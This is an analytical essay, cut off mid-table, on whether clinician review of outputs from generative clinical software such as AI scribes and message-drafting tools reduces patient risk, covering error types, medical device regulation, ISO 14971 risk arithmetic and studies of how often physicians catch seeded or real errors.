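# Clinician review as a risk control for generative clinical software

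## What does it mean to say that a clinician checks every output?

Generative clinical software uses a generative model, usually a large language model, to produce text, images or advice for use in patient care. Makers often defend the safety of these products by pointing to clinician review, in which a qualified health professional reads each output, and may edit or reject it, before it takes effect. Some makers also argue that this check makes the product low risk or keeps it outside medical device law.

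The check has to catch errors like one reported in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The study ran recorded and scripted consultations through three commercial ambient scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and added that this was the full dose. The draft note said 500 mg up to four times daily, which is half that dose. No real patient was involved, but in a clinic the draft would go to a doctor to sign. A doctor who read the line and remembered the conversation could correct the error by changing one number. If the doctor signed without noticing, the wrong dose would enter the record, and the next clinician to open it would take it for the doctor's own instruction. Fox and colleagues, who build evaluation tools commercially,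 counted errors in drafts but did not measure how many a signing clinician would catch.

Dose errors also occur in live use. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. In 19 of these drafts (5.3%), the physician found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) list an improper medication dose among the serious errors, along with a false statement that the patient should stay on the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

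### The products, and what a reviewer can compare them with

Scribes are the most familiar of these products, but makers of quite different software also say that clinicians check the output. Checking a draft means comparing it with something, and what clinicians compare it with varies a good deal.

| Product | What it drafts | What the reviewer can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribe | The note of a consultation | Memory of the visit, plus a transcript or recording if the product keeps one |
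| Message drafting | A reply to a patient's message | The message and the patient's chart |
| Record summary or discharge letter | A short account of an existing record | The full record, if the reviewer opens it |
| Draft radiology report | Findings from a scan or X-ray | The image |
| Clinical decision support | A possible diagnosis, test or treatment | The patient, the chart and the reviewer's own knowledge, or nothing at hand |

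A radiologist is in the best position, since the image is on the screen and does not fade. Memory does. The Davis physicians rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and for a quarter of the drafts the gap was more than 21 hours. With a record summary the evidence exists, but reading it is the very work that the summary was meant to save, and a doctor who has never met the patient may have no reason to doubt a false entry. (Fortune (2025) reported on a healthy young Londoner who was invited to a diabetic eye screening and then found AI-generated summaries in his record.)

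Decision support can give the reviewer the least information for checking an output. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), describes a product that suggests diagnoses while showing little or none of its reasoning. A clinician can still disagree, but only by working out the diagnosis from scratch.

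Some of these products are further along than others. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given "breakthrough" status, meant to speed a device through review, to two tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft the report. As of September 2026, it had not authorised any generative device. Scribes, by contrast, are already widely used, and The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* counts 27 different ones in use in England.

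### The types of error

A fabrication is content with no basis in the visit, the chart or the image. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In a chest-pain case, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed a definite aspirin allergy. That error could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Ontario ran two simulated recordings through the scribes of the 20 vendors it later approved. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario found in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) that nine of the 20 had invented material, including the statement "no masses found".

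An omission is a relevant fact that the draft leaves out. It was the most common fault at Davis, found in 18% of rated drafts, and 17 of the 20 Ontario scribes left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. Because an omission leaves no visible error in the draft, the reviewer has to recall the missing fact unprompted or go back to the source.

Distortion occurs when the draft changes something that somebody did say. The halved paracetamol dose is one example, and 12 of the 20 Ontario scribes recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, collected a case in which a scribe reversed a test result by dropping "null" from "null demyelination". Drafts can also change tense and certainty. Fox and colleagues found an ECG recorded as done when the patient still had to book it, and a thumb splint recorded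 as applied when the clinician had mentioned it and immediately taken it back. Some distortions are odd enough to be obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic, describes a case in which the heart drug nebivolol became a remark that the patient reports no fun.

Wrong advice is a recommendation that it would be a mistake to follow. The same cardiologists caught a draft with the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", and a Davis physician found an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which had never been part of the plan. In a scribe's note, such advice is also a fabrication, and the clinician can catch it just by remembering the visit. Decision support software, however, may have every fact right and still recommend the wrong treatment. The reviewer then needs clinical knowledge to catch the error, because there is no original to check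 against.

The number of errors there are to catch depends heavily on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues had AI models try to refute every suspected error in 565 notes, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one that the models did not refute. They then changed only the instruction to the reviewing model on a sample of 115 notes. The share of those notes with a failure was 27.8% under the strict instruction and 96.5% under a lenient one, modelled on what an informal reader would want fixed before signing. Any reported share of errors that clinicians catch therefore also depends on what was counted as an error.

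### Medical devices, intended use and risk class

Whether the law treats software as a medical device depends mainly on its intended use (in British law, its "intended purpose"), meaning what the manufacturer says the product is for. In Great Britain, software is a device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The regulator, the MHRA, looks for that intention in the instructions, labelling and advertising. It gives the example of a scribe that only summarises consultations, which is not a device but would be one if its maker advertised that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A general disclaimer does not help if the sales material makes medical claims. Britain sorts devices into risk classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and from Class IIa upwards an outside body must certify the product before it goes on sale. A manufacturer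 therefore saves a good deal of time and money if its product stays in Class I, and more if it is not a device at all.

### Four meanings of "human in the loop"

Manufacturers, regulators and clinicians all use the phrase "human in the loop", and they do not always mean the same arrangement by it.

From here on, "clinician review" means that a clinician approves each output before it takes effect. This is part of the usual definition of an AI scribe. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, Coristine and Benis, 2025) describes products that generate notes for a practitioner to review, revise and approve.

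Being free to override is a weaker arrangement. The clinician may ignore or reverse an output, but no step in the work requires anyone to examine it. One example is a suggested diagnosis shown at the edge of a screen. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* criticizes manufacturers for often being vague on this point, which leaves clinicians unsure whether they may rely on the output or should first reach their own view.

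In other systems, a person audits a sample of the outputs. Hardian Health, a regulatory consultancy, gives the example of its client Oxipit, whose software reports normal chest X-rays by itself and takes them off the radiologist's list, while a human regularly checks some of the results. Auditing can reveal that a product makes too many mistakes or has got worse, but it can stop a given mistake from reaching a patient only if that case is in the sample and the auditor gets to it in time.

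Finally, "human in the loop" can mean only that a clinician is formally responsible. McDonald (2026), writing for an Australian medical indemnity insurer, explains in *Lost in 'transcription'* that a note in the record counts as reviewed and approved by the clinician, whether or not the clinician looked at it. In her worked example, a doctor correctly treats a probable blood clot in a patient's leg and leaves the note to the scribe. The doctor, though responsible for the note from the start, examines it closely only after the patient complains to the regulator, and then discovers that it records the swelling measured in the examination as something the patient reported. Ontario's arrangement had a similar gap. Doctors received guidelines telling them to review the drafts, but the scribes were not required to make them confirm that they had.

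A manufacturer can switch between these meanings without saying anything false. For example, the statement "A clinician is always responsible for the final note" is true even in a clinic where nobody reads the notes.

### What manufacturers use the claim for

The boldest use of the claim that a clinician checks every output is to keep a product outside device law. In its July 2026 guidance the MHRA lists scribes, coding tools and letter-drafting tools that are not devices, and in every example a clinician reviews the output. But the reason the MHRA gives each time is that the product only transcribes, summarises or organises information, and a tool that suggests diagnoses "for a clinician's review" is still a device. So in Britain a promise of review is not what exempts a product, though Fox and colleagues read the guidance that way. (US law has its own criteria, which give the reviewer a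 larger role.) The Royal College of Physicians objects even to the MHRA's line, because choosing what to put in a summary already involves judgement about what matters clinically. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, has met this problem in practice. According to The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny*, developers told the agency that their scribes merely summarise, while users told it that the scribes frequently propose diagnoses and treatments the clinician never mentioned.

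A manufacturer that accepts that its product is a device may still use the claim that a clinician checks every output to seek a lower class. British rules put software in Class IIa or higher if it allows "direct diagnosis", which includes supplying the decisive information for a diagnosis. The manufacturer can argue that its output is never decisive, because a clinician weighs it and makes the decision. The same rules weaken this argument, because they also count a claim that the software supports a clinician in diagnostic tasks as direct diagnosis. Hardian Health nevertheless thinks that manufacturers commonly make the claim to keep the class low, and that they use the clinician to shift risk from the product to its users.

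The claim also appears in the risk file, where the manufacturer lists each hazard, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, records the risk controls (the measures that lower either figure) and states the residual risk. Recording "the clinician reviews the note" as a control lowers the estimated probability of harm. How much it should lower the estimate depends on the detection rate, the share of erroneous outputs that reviewers notice and adequately correct. The MHRA wants manufacturers to reduce risk first through design, then through other protective measures, and last through warnings. An instruction to check the draft, with nothing in the product to make the check happen, looks much closer to a warning than to design. Some in the industry seem to accept that a clinician's signature is not enough on its own. In Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), Tim Cooper,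 a GP and clinical safety officer at the scribe maker Heidi, argues that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically.

These uses call for different evidence. The outcome of a dispute over whether a product is a device depends largely on what its maker says it is for, so the maker could win without ever having watched a clinician review anything. The entry in the risk file, however, can be wrong, because it is a claim about what clinicians do.

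### The case for relying on the clinician

The manufacturers' argument is stronger than their marketing makes it sound. *What To Do When An AI Scribe Gets It Wrong*, by Steimberg, on one scribe vendor's website, says that an error in a note does not mean the technology has failed, only that the clinician's role in the loop has begun. By that reasoning, no error could ever count against the product. The stronger version of the argument is as follows.

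Medicine has long depended on people signing what others have prepared. Doctors sign letters that secretaries typed from their dictation, and senior doctors sign off the notes and plans of trainees, who also make mistakes. *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* points out that Medicare rules in the United States already require the person responsible for a patient's care to review and sign entries in the record, whether or not AI was used. On this view, an AI scribe changes who writes the first draft, but the clinician's review remains the safeguard.

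The reviewer is also unusually well informed. The doctor was in the room, examined the patient and may have known them for years. Davis physicians spotted that an anxiety drug in the draft belonged to the patient's spouse, and that a drug listed as stopped yesterday had been stopped years ago. The doctor also checks the draft before signing it, when a wrong dose has not yet hurt anybody.

Notes that clinicians write themselves also contain errors. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes existing intensive-care documentation as prone to error, especially omission. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of AI-drafted notes and in 20% of notes that physicians had written for the same visits. The rating method was crude, but a fair test would compare a reviewed draft with what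 a tired doctor types at the end of the day. Saving time also matters, and the Dutch-speaking cardiologists reported spending about 30% less time on documentation per visit.

All of this supports the view that clinicians can catch errors, but the manufacturers are relying on them to generally do so. The analogy with older kinds of signing is also imperfect. A doctor who dictates a letter has chosen every sentence and reads it back to check that the typist heard correctly, whereas scribe software selects what to include, and that selection may be wrong. Signing off a trainee's work is different too, because the trainee can say which parts they were unsure about.

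When Ontario's auditor, Shelley Spence, published her findings, the minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, and that the errors had come up only in testing. Spence said that her own doctor had used a scribe at a recent visit and that she had asked the doctor to look at the transcript afterwards, CJME reported. It is hard to verify that practitioners always review the notes from the records that most products keep. At Davis, physicians left 143 of 960 drafts unedited, but they also found no problem with about two thirds of the drafts they rated, so a physician may have read an unedited note carefully and found it correct. Healthwatch England's cases are easier to interpret because they concern errors already in patients' records, which the patients themselves often noticed.

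## How much risk can a reviewer remove?

Manufacturers use ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, to estimate the effect of risk controls such as clinician review. The standard can also be used for products that are not devices, so the maker of a scribe that falls outside device law could make the same estimates.

### From hazard to harm

Van Vroonhoven, who convened the working group responsible for the standard, explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes somebody to a hazard. Harm is the injury itself. When a scribe wrote a false aspirin allergy into a draft chest-pain note, the false entry was the hazard. The situation becomes hazardous when a clinician signs the note, because anyone who treats the patient afterwards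 may rely on it. Harm follows only if the patient later has a heart attack and a doctor withholds aspirin because of the entry.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Manufacturers often plot the two on a chart that shows which combinations are negligible, which need further reduction and which are unacceptable. They may also split the probability into P1, the chance that a hazardous situation arises, and P2, the chance that it then leads to harm. Clinician review lowers P1 by stopping some errors from reaching the signed record, but it doesn't change the severity of those that get through.

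Clinician review lowers risk only by making harm less likely, so its effect on the assessed risk is limited when nobody knows the probabilities. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, argue that the chance of harm from a fabricated answer is so hard to estimate that manufacturers will fall back on ranking such errors by severity alone. They think this distorts the result, because the manufacturer can assume the worst and overstate the risk, or choose a low severity and understate it. Ranking by severity alone would also leave out the effect of review.

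### Where a reviewer falls in the order of controls

ISO 14971 ranks risk controls in the order that the MHRA follows, with design first and warnings last. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the EU's medical device law, makes that order compulsory. Safe design removes the hazard, for example by preventing a scribe from writing up a physical examination after a telephone call, so that it cannot invent one. Protective measures leave the hazard in place but guard against it. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors, the study of how people use equipment, gives software interlocks and alerts as examples. The lowest rank, information for safety, includes instructions and training as well as warnings.

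The clinician is not on this list because the clinician is not part of the product. A manufacturer can supply only something that prompts the clinician to check, and the control's rank depends on what it supplies. An instruction in the manual to "check before use" is information for safety. Software that cannot file a note until the clinician has confirmed each drug dose is closer to an interlock, and so to a protective measure.

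The FDA gives practical reasons for ranking information last. Users have to remember it or look it up, they may not have the manual to hand, and they gradually forget what they learn in training. For clinician review, the detection rate is the share of erroneous notes that clinicians check, multiplied by the share of errors they catch and correct in those notes. If they checked 60% of the notes and caught 80% of the errors in them, the detection rate would be 48%. Even a clinician who never missed an error would have to check 90% of the notes to reach a detection rate of 90%. When clinicians are only instructed to review notes, the share they check depends on habit and workload, but an enforced review step can raise it towards 100%.

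Enforcement does less for the second share. A clinician in a hurry can tick a box marked "I have reviewed this note" without reading the note. A step that the clinician cannot complete without looking at the dose is better, but it does not help them notice a symptom omitted elsewhere in the note.

Some of the wording that manufacturers rely on may not count as a risk control. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a set of answers from the British standards body, separates instructions for safe use from warnings about the risk that remains. An instruction may make a use error less likely, but BSI wants manufacturers to justify any credit they take for it and doubts that it will be enough by itself. A warning about the remaining risk cannot reduce it. A manufacturer might therefore claim a little risk reduction for "Compare each dose with the transcript" but should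 claim none for "AI-generated notes may contain errors".

A manufacturer might argue that a clinician who signs without reading is at fault for breaking the instructions. The related standard on usability partly supports this argument. Its category of "abnormal use" covers deliberate acts that no reasonable interface could prevent, and intentional disregard of safety information is one of its examples. But van Vroonhoven points out that a use error can also be a failure to act, and that manufacturers must plan for misuse that follows from "readily predictable human behaviour". Skimming the last note of a long clinic is surely predictable. Even when the use is abnormal, the manufacturer still has to consider controls outside the interface.

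Every control needs evidence, whatever its rank. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer must verify that it has put the control in place and, separately, that the control works. Instructions and training are the weakest kind of control. If users make errors on critical tasks in testing, the FDA does not accept a promise of better instructions or more training unless the manufacturer also supplies data showing that these reduce the risk. A risk file that lists "the clinician reviews the note" as a control and cites just the user manual shows only that the instruction exists.

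### The guidance written for AI

Manufacturers of AI devices have a companion to ISO 14971, but it offers little help here. BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), published jointly with the American standards association AAMI, gives guidance on machine learning without changing the standard's process. It lists reduced clinician oversight as one way these systems differ from older software. An international document based on it followed in June 2026. ISO's final draft (2026) calls human oversight "critical" for devices that act with some autonomy, but the document's published scope excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, which rules out most generative clinical software.

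NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a commentary from a testing and certification body, calls this exclusion "conceptually leaky" because language models fit the document's own definition of machine learning. The commentary also reports that the document lists overtrust among its hazards but seldom explains how to measure them. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, says in its own discussion of overtrust that manufacturers sometimes require a human in the loop when the AI is less confident, and that human behaviour then introduces other risks. A manufacturer who wants to quantify how much risk clinician review removes has to work it out from first principles.

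### The arithmetic of review

The calculation needs four quantities:

harmful escapes = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate) × chance that an escaped error causes harm

In the standard's terms, P1 is the error rate times the share of errors that escape review, and P2 is the chance that an escaped error harms a patient. Suppose, for illustration, that a scribe drafts 10,000 notes and that 3% of them, or 300, contain one potentially harmful error. The 3% figure is plausible, since the physicians at Davis found potentially serious errors in 5.3% of the drafts they rated. Suppose also that one in ten escaped errors harms a patient.

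| Detection rate | Errors that escape | Patients harmed | Review divides risk by | Probability of harm per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no review) | 300 | 30 | 1 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 30% | 210 | 21 | 1.4 | 2.1 in 1,000 |
| 60% | 120 | 12 | 2.5 | 1.2 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 30 | 3 | 10 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 3 | 0.3 | 100 | 3 in 100,000 |

Review divides the risk by 1/(1 − detection rate), which rises fastest when the detection rate is already high. If there are 300 errors, reviewers who catch 30% of them remove 90 but divide the risk by only about 1.4. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% catches only 27 more errors, but it cuts the number missed from 30 to 3 and so makes the remaining risk ten times smaller.

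Risk files usually group probabilities into broad bands. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* gives an example scale in which harm is "frequent" from one in 1,000 upwards, "probable" from one in 10,000 and "occasional" from one in 100,000. Because each threshold is a tenth of the one before, a control is certain to move a hazard down one band only if it divides the hazard's probability by ten. For clinician review, that means detecting 90% of errors, and moving the hazard down two bands means detecting 99%. In the example, reviewers who catch 60% of the errors leave the hazard in "frequent", where it started.

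A lower detection rate can be enough if the hazard starts near the bottom of its band. The example's rate of 3 in 1,000 is three times the threshold, so a detection rate just above two thirds would move it into "probable". At 1.1 in 1,000, catching one error in ten would be enough. A slightly optimistic estimate of the error rate can then change the band, even if reviewers do nothing differently. A manufacturer that claims review lowers the risk by a whole band, without giving its starting figure, is in effect claiming a 90% detection rate.

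A manufacturer can also have a respectable reason for omitting the risk before review. Van Vroonhoven advises against estimating a device's risk without a control that is always part of its design, since nobody will ever use the device that way. A manufacturer might apply this advice to an enforced review step and record only the risk after review. But enforcing the step doesn't guarantee the clinician's attention, and a single combined figure would hide the detection rate on which the risk reduction depends.

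Manufacturers may express the probability of harm per use, per device or across a population, and the choice can make the same risk look small or large. At a rate of three harms per 10,000 notes, a scribe that drafts ten million notes a year would harm 3,000 patients.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula treats every error as equally easy to catch. If 30 of the 300 errors are severe and 270 are mild, reviewers who catch all the severe errors and 240 of the mild ones have a detection rate of 90%. Reviewers who catch 262 mild errors and only 8 severe ones have the same rate, but they miss 22 severe errors. Either pattern is plausible. A careful doctor may check the doses first, but a halved dose of paracetamol looks ordinary on the page and is harder to spot than a heart drug replaced by a remark about having no fun.

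Ashkon Rasooli, a medical software consultant, makes a related point in Greenlight Guru's *Generative AI in MedTech* (2026), a software vendor's podcast. He argues that people rarely base a decision on a fabrication they can see is absurd, so the dangerous ones look legitimate. This is an opinion, not a measurement. If it is right, the errors that survive review are the plausible ones, and the next clinician is more likely to act on them than on the average error in a draft. That would affect the last term of the formula too, because a manufacturer that estimated the chance of harm from all errors would set it too low. Van Vroonhoven's advice to assess each hazardous situation separately helps because it rules out using one detection rate for the whole product.

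Reviewers may also miss more errors in the consultations that produce the most errors. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 visits are straightforward. Their notes contain 80 errors, and reviewers catch 95% of them. The other 2,000 visits are long and noisy, their notes contain 220 errors, and reviewers catch half. A manufacturer that planted one error in each note of a random sample would measure an average detection rate of 86% and predict that reviewers would miss 42 of the 300 errors. They would actually miss 114, because most of the real errors are in the notes where reviewers catch only half.

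The benefit of a second check depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. If two reviewers each catch 90% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will let through 1%, or three errors out of 300. If both miss the same 30 errors, all 30 will get through and the second reviewer will have added nothing. The real figure will usually lie in between, depending on what each reviewer can see. A colleague who was not at the consultation cannot notice that the note leaves out a symptom. Rasooli recommends an independent AI agent that checks each output before the user sees it, but checking the note against the same faulty transcript the scribe used will not reveal the transcript's errors.

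Entries in the risk file can depend on each other in a similar way. A manufacturer may list fabricated findings, wrong doses and missing allergies as separate hazards and enter clinician review as the control for each. If the clinician is too rushed to read the note, the control fails for all three hazards at once. Van Vroonhoven warns that using one control for two independent risks can make the overall risk unacceptable even when each risk looks acceptable by itself.

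Review can also create new risks. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check that a control does not do this, and Onitiu and colleagues mention automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking, as a problem that a control may create. More directly, a reviewer may misremember the visit and change a correct line to a wrong one. In the example, 9,700 notes start without a harmful error. If reviewers introduced a harmful error into three in every 1,000 of these, they would add 29 errors, about as many as escape at a detection rate of 90%. Better detection would not remove these added errors, so they limit how far review can reduce the risk.

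The detection rate may also fall as the software improves. A reviewer who has read fifty clean notes in a row has little reason to expect an error in the next one. Suppose a new model makes a tenth as many errors, 30 in 10,000 notes, and the detection rate halves.

| Detection rate with the old model | Errors that escape, old model | Detection rate with the new model | Errors that escape, new model |
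|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 210 | 15% | 25.5 |
| 90% | 30 | 45% | 16.5 |
| 99% | 3 | 49.5% | 15.2 |

Where reviewers caught few errors to begin with, nearly all of the improvement reaches the patient. Where they caught 90%, a model that is ten times better makes the notes less than twice as safe. Where they caught 99%, five times as many errors escape review with the better model as with the old one. Under these assumptions, the break-even point is a starting detection rate of about 95%. Few clinics are likely to start above it, so a better model would normally still make notes safer. But a manufacturer that assumed in its risk file that reviewers would still catch 90% of errors would predict three escaped errors per 10,000 notes, when the true number would be 16 or 17.

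## How often do clinicians catch errors in drafted messages and notes?

Very few studies have measured how often clinicians catch errors made by generative clinical software. The clearest attempt is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, reports that 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained seeded errors, which researchers insert deliberately to test whether reviewers catch them.

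### Four errors and 20 physicians

One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to the summary on epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. The error in the ketoacidosis draft was at the high end of that range, with only five physicians flagging it.

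Seven to nine physicians (35–45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Another four to eight must therefore have edited the draft but left the error in. Only one physician corrected all four drafts.

In a survey after the task, 95% of participants still called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them, 75% thought them safe to use, and 70% thought them accurate, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 14 of the 15 physicians who considered the drafts safe had just sent one or more faulty replies.

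### From misses to a detection rate

Twenty physicians with four errors each had 80 chances to catch one. If the number of physicians who missed each error ranged from 13 to 15, they missed 54 to 58 in total and caught 22 to 26, a detection rate of 28% to 33%. PcMED Project reports that the average participant missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, which gives a similar detection rate of 33.4%. In the earlier example of 10,000 notes, a 30% detection rate left 210 of 300 errors uncaught and reduced the risk by a factor of only 1.4.

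The estimate is rough because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval would be about 19% to 43% if the 80 chances to catch an error were independent, but they were not, because each physician had four of them and some physicians are more careful than others. Without the one physician who caught everything, the detection rate falls to between 24% and 29%.

The study used four errors, and a different four might have been much easier or harder to catch, which the confidence intervals don't account for. The study also can't show which of the four was hardest to catch. Five catches out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 47%, so the difference between five catches and seven could easily be chance. The results are good evidence that these physicians' detection rate for errors of this kind was far below 90%, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish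 a rate of 25% from one of 40%.

### What the simulation may overstate or understate

Physicians may catch more errors in practice, because a doctor who knows the child or worries about a real patient's swollen leg has more reason to stop and think than one working through invented messages. Clinicians in live use can also ignore a draft and write their own reply, in which case any errors in the draft do no harm. Early hospital pilots found that clinicians used between 12% and 20% of drafts.

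But physicians may also do worse in practice. The participants had 18 messages to deal with and no clinic to run at the same time. They presumably knew that researchers would look at what they sent. Errors were also common, appearing in four of the 18 drafts (22%). A reviewer would have much less reason to be suspicious of a product that makes a serious mistake in one draft in 50.

Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so it is hard to say whether the simulation overstates or understates detection overall. But a manufacturer claiming a 90% detection rate would have to argue that the artificial setting caused about six of every seven misses.

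### What other studies of drafted replies measure

There is more research on drafted replies, but very little of it examines whether clinicians catch errors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, not including Biro's. In most of them, people scored drafts for qualities such as accuracy and empathy. Others measured how often clinicians used the drafts, how heavily they edited them or how long they took. These results help a hospital decide whether the drafts are worth having, but they don't show how many errors a clinician would miss.

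Two of the studies came closer to measuring how often clinicians catch errors. In Chen and colleagues' study, radiation oncologists worked with replies to 100 hypothetical patient messages, and about 7% of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death that review would have to catch. In Tailor and colleagues' study, replies that combined a GPT-4 draft with an expert's work scored higher for quality than replies from the experts alone or the AI alone. This is evidence for drafting with review, but a quality score for the final reply doesn't measure how many errors were in the draft or how many of them the expert removed.

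*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) counted 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. Common measures in these studies included message length and edit distance, the amount of text that changes between the draft and the final version. In live pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly every draft they used.

Many of these studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced, so their scores for draft quality are now mostly of historical interest. Biro's result should stay relevant longer because it measures how well doctors catch errors. Drafts from newer models probably contain fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be more plausible.

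More recent work also focuses on improving the draft. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), researchers there improved accuracy by 33% by adapting the AI to how individual physicians write. One of them, the family doctor Tim Burdick, said he did not foresee the software answering patients without a clinician editing the reply first. Better drafts leave clinicians fewer errors to catch, but the researchers assume that clinicians will catch the rest.

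### What physicians found in their own scribe notes

The pilot at the University of California, Davis, is among the most detailed sources on errors in the live use of scribes. Its physicians rated 356 drafts for four kinds of problem and scored each problem from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected it).

| Problem | Drafts affected | Mild to moderate (1–3) | Serious (4–5) |
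|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 57 | 7 |
| Fabrication | 41 (11.5%) | 32 | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 28 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 2 |

An accidental inclusion is something that came up in the visit but that the draft got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. Fabrications were about twice as likely as omissions to be serious (22% versus 11%). The 23 serious problems were in 19 drafts, which gives the 5.3% figure.

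None of this gives a detection rate, because a draft counted as clean if the physician overlooked its error. Leaving false alarms aside, the share of drafts with a reported error is the true share multiplied by the physicians' detection rate, and the survey measured only that product. Its results are equally consistent with serious errors in 5.9% of drafts if the physicians noticed 90% of them, 8.9% if they noticed 60%, and nearly 18% if they did no better than Biro's participants and noticed 30%.

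Taylor and colleagues conclude that 94.7% of the drafts were free of significant errors. That figure is right only if the physicians missed nothing. They may well have been more attentive than usual, because the form asked them about each kind of problem. But they could report an omission only if they remembered the missing fact, usually hours after the visit, so the count of omissions is probably the least complete. The physicians were volunteers and early adopters of the technology, and most of them rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested. The survey covered the draft rather than the signed note, so it doesn't show whether the physicians corrected every error they found.

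A pilot in Hawaii has the same weakness. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians who produced more than 25,000 notes with Abridge's AI scribe. The clinicians audited their own notes before filing them, and the study assessed safety from their ratings of 494 notes, 87% of which they scored favourably for accuracy. Those ratings would not reflect errors the clinicians had missed, such as a wrong dose.

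Other evidence suggests that unaided clinicians may find only some of the errors. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor's preprint by Bergman and colleagues that compared AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 consultations. Unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The vendor had deliberately made the automated reviewer more sensitive, and it may have flagged things that a doctor would reasonably ignore, so these figures don't show that clinicians caught a quarter of the errors. But the gap is large enough that an unaided clinician finding no errors is weak evidence that a note has none.

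### Why the amount of editing is a poor substitute

Software can record how much of a draft a clinician changes, so it is tempting to use the amount of editing as a substitute for the error detection rate. At Davis, physicians changed 9.0% of the words in the median note. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

These differences are weak evidence of who was catching errors. Correcting a halved dose of paracetamol means changing one number in a note of several hundred words, while turning paragraphs into bullet points can change much of the note without correcting any errors. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compared drafts with final notes and found that clinicians mostly cut, merged and reorganised the text. In Biro's simulation, for each faulty message, several physicians edited the text but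 left the error in.

Even when clinicians change the medical content of a draft, they may not be correcting a software error. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, used AI models to analyse edits to a deployed scribe's notes from 30,000 real encounters. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one clinical change that the scribe's inputs did not support. A doctor might improve a note by adding a laboratory result that the scribe never had, or a suspicion that nobody voiced during the visit.

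Editing data are still useful when tracked over time. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring how many notes clinicians edit heavily or leave untouched. If a physician who used to change a tenth of every draft now changes nothing, the physician may have stopped reading, or the scribe's drafts may now better fit what that physician wants. Such a change is a reason to investigate which has happened.

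### Signed notes compared with recordings

The direct way to find errors that clinicians missed is to compare the signed note with a recording of what people said. The best example predates generative scribes. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers carefully made their own transcript of each recording and compared the note with that transcript at every stage.

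| Stage | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 8,161 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
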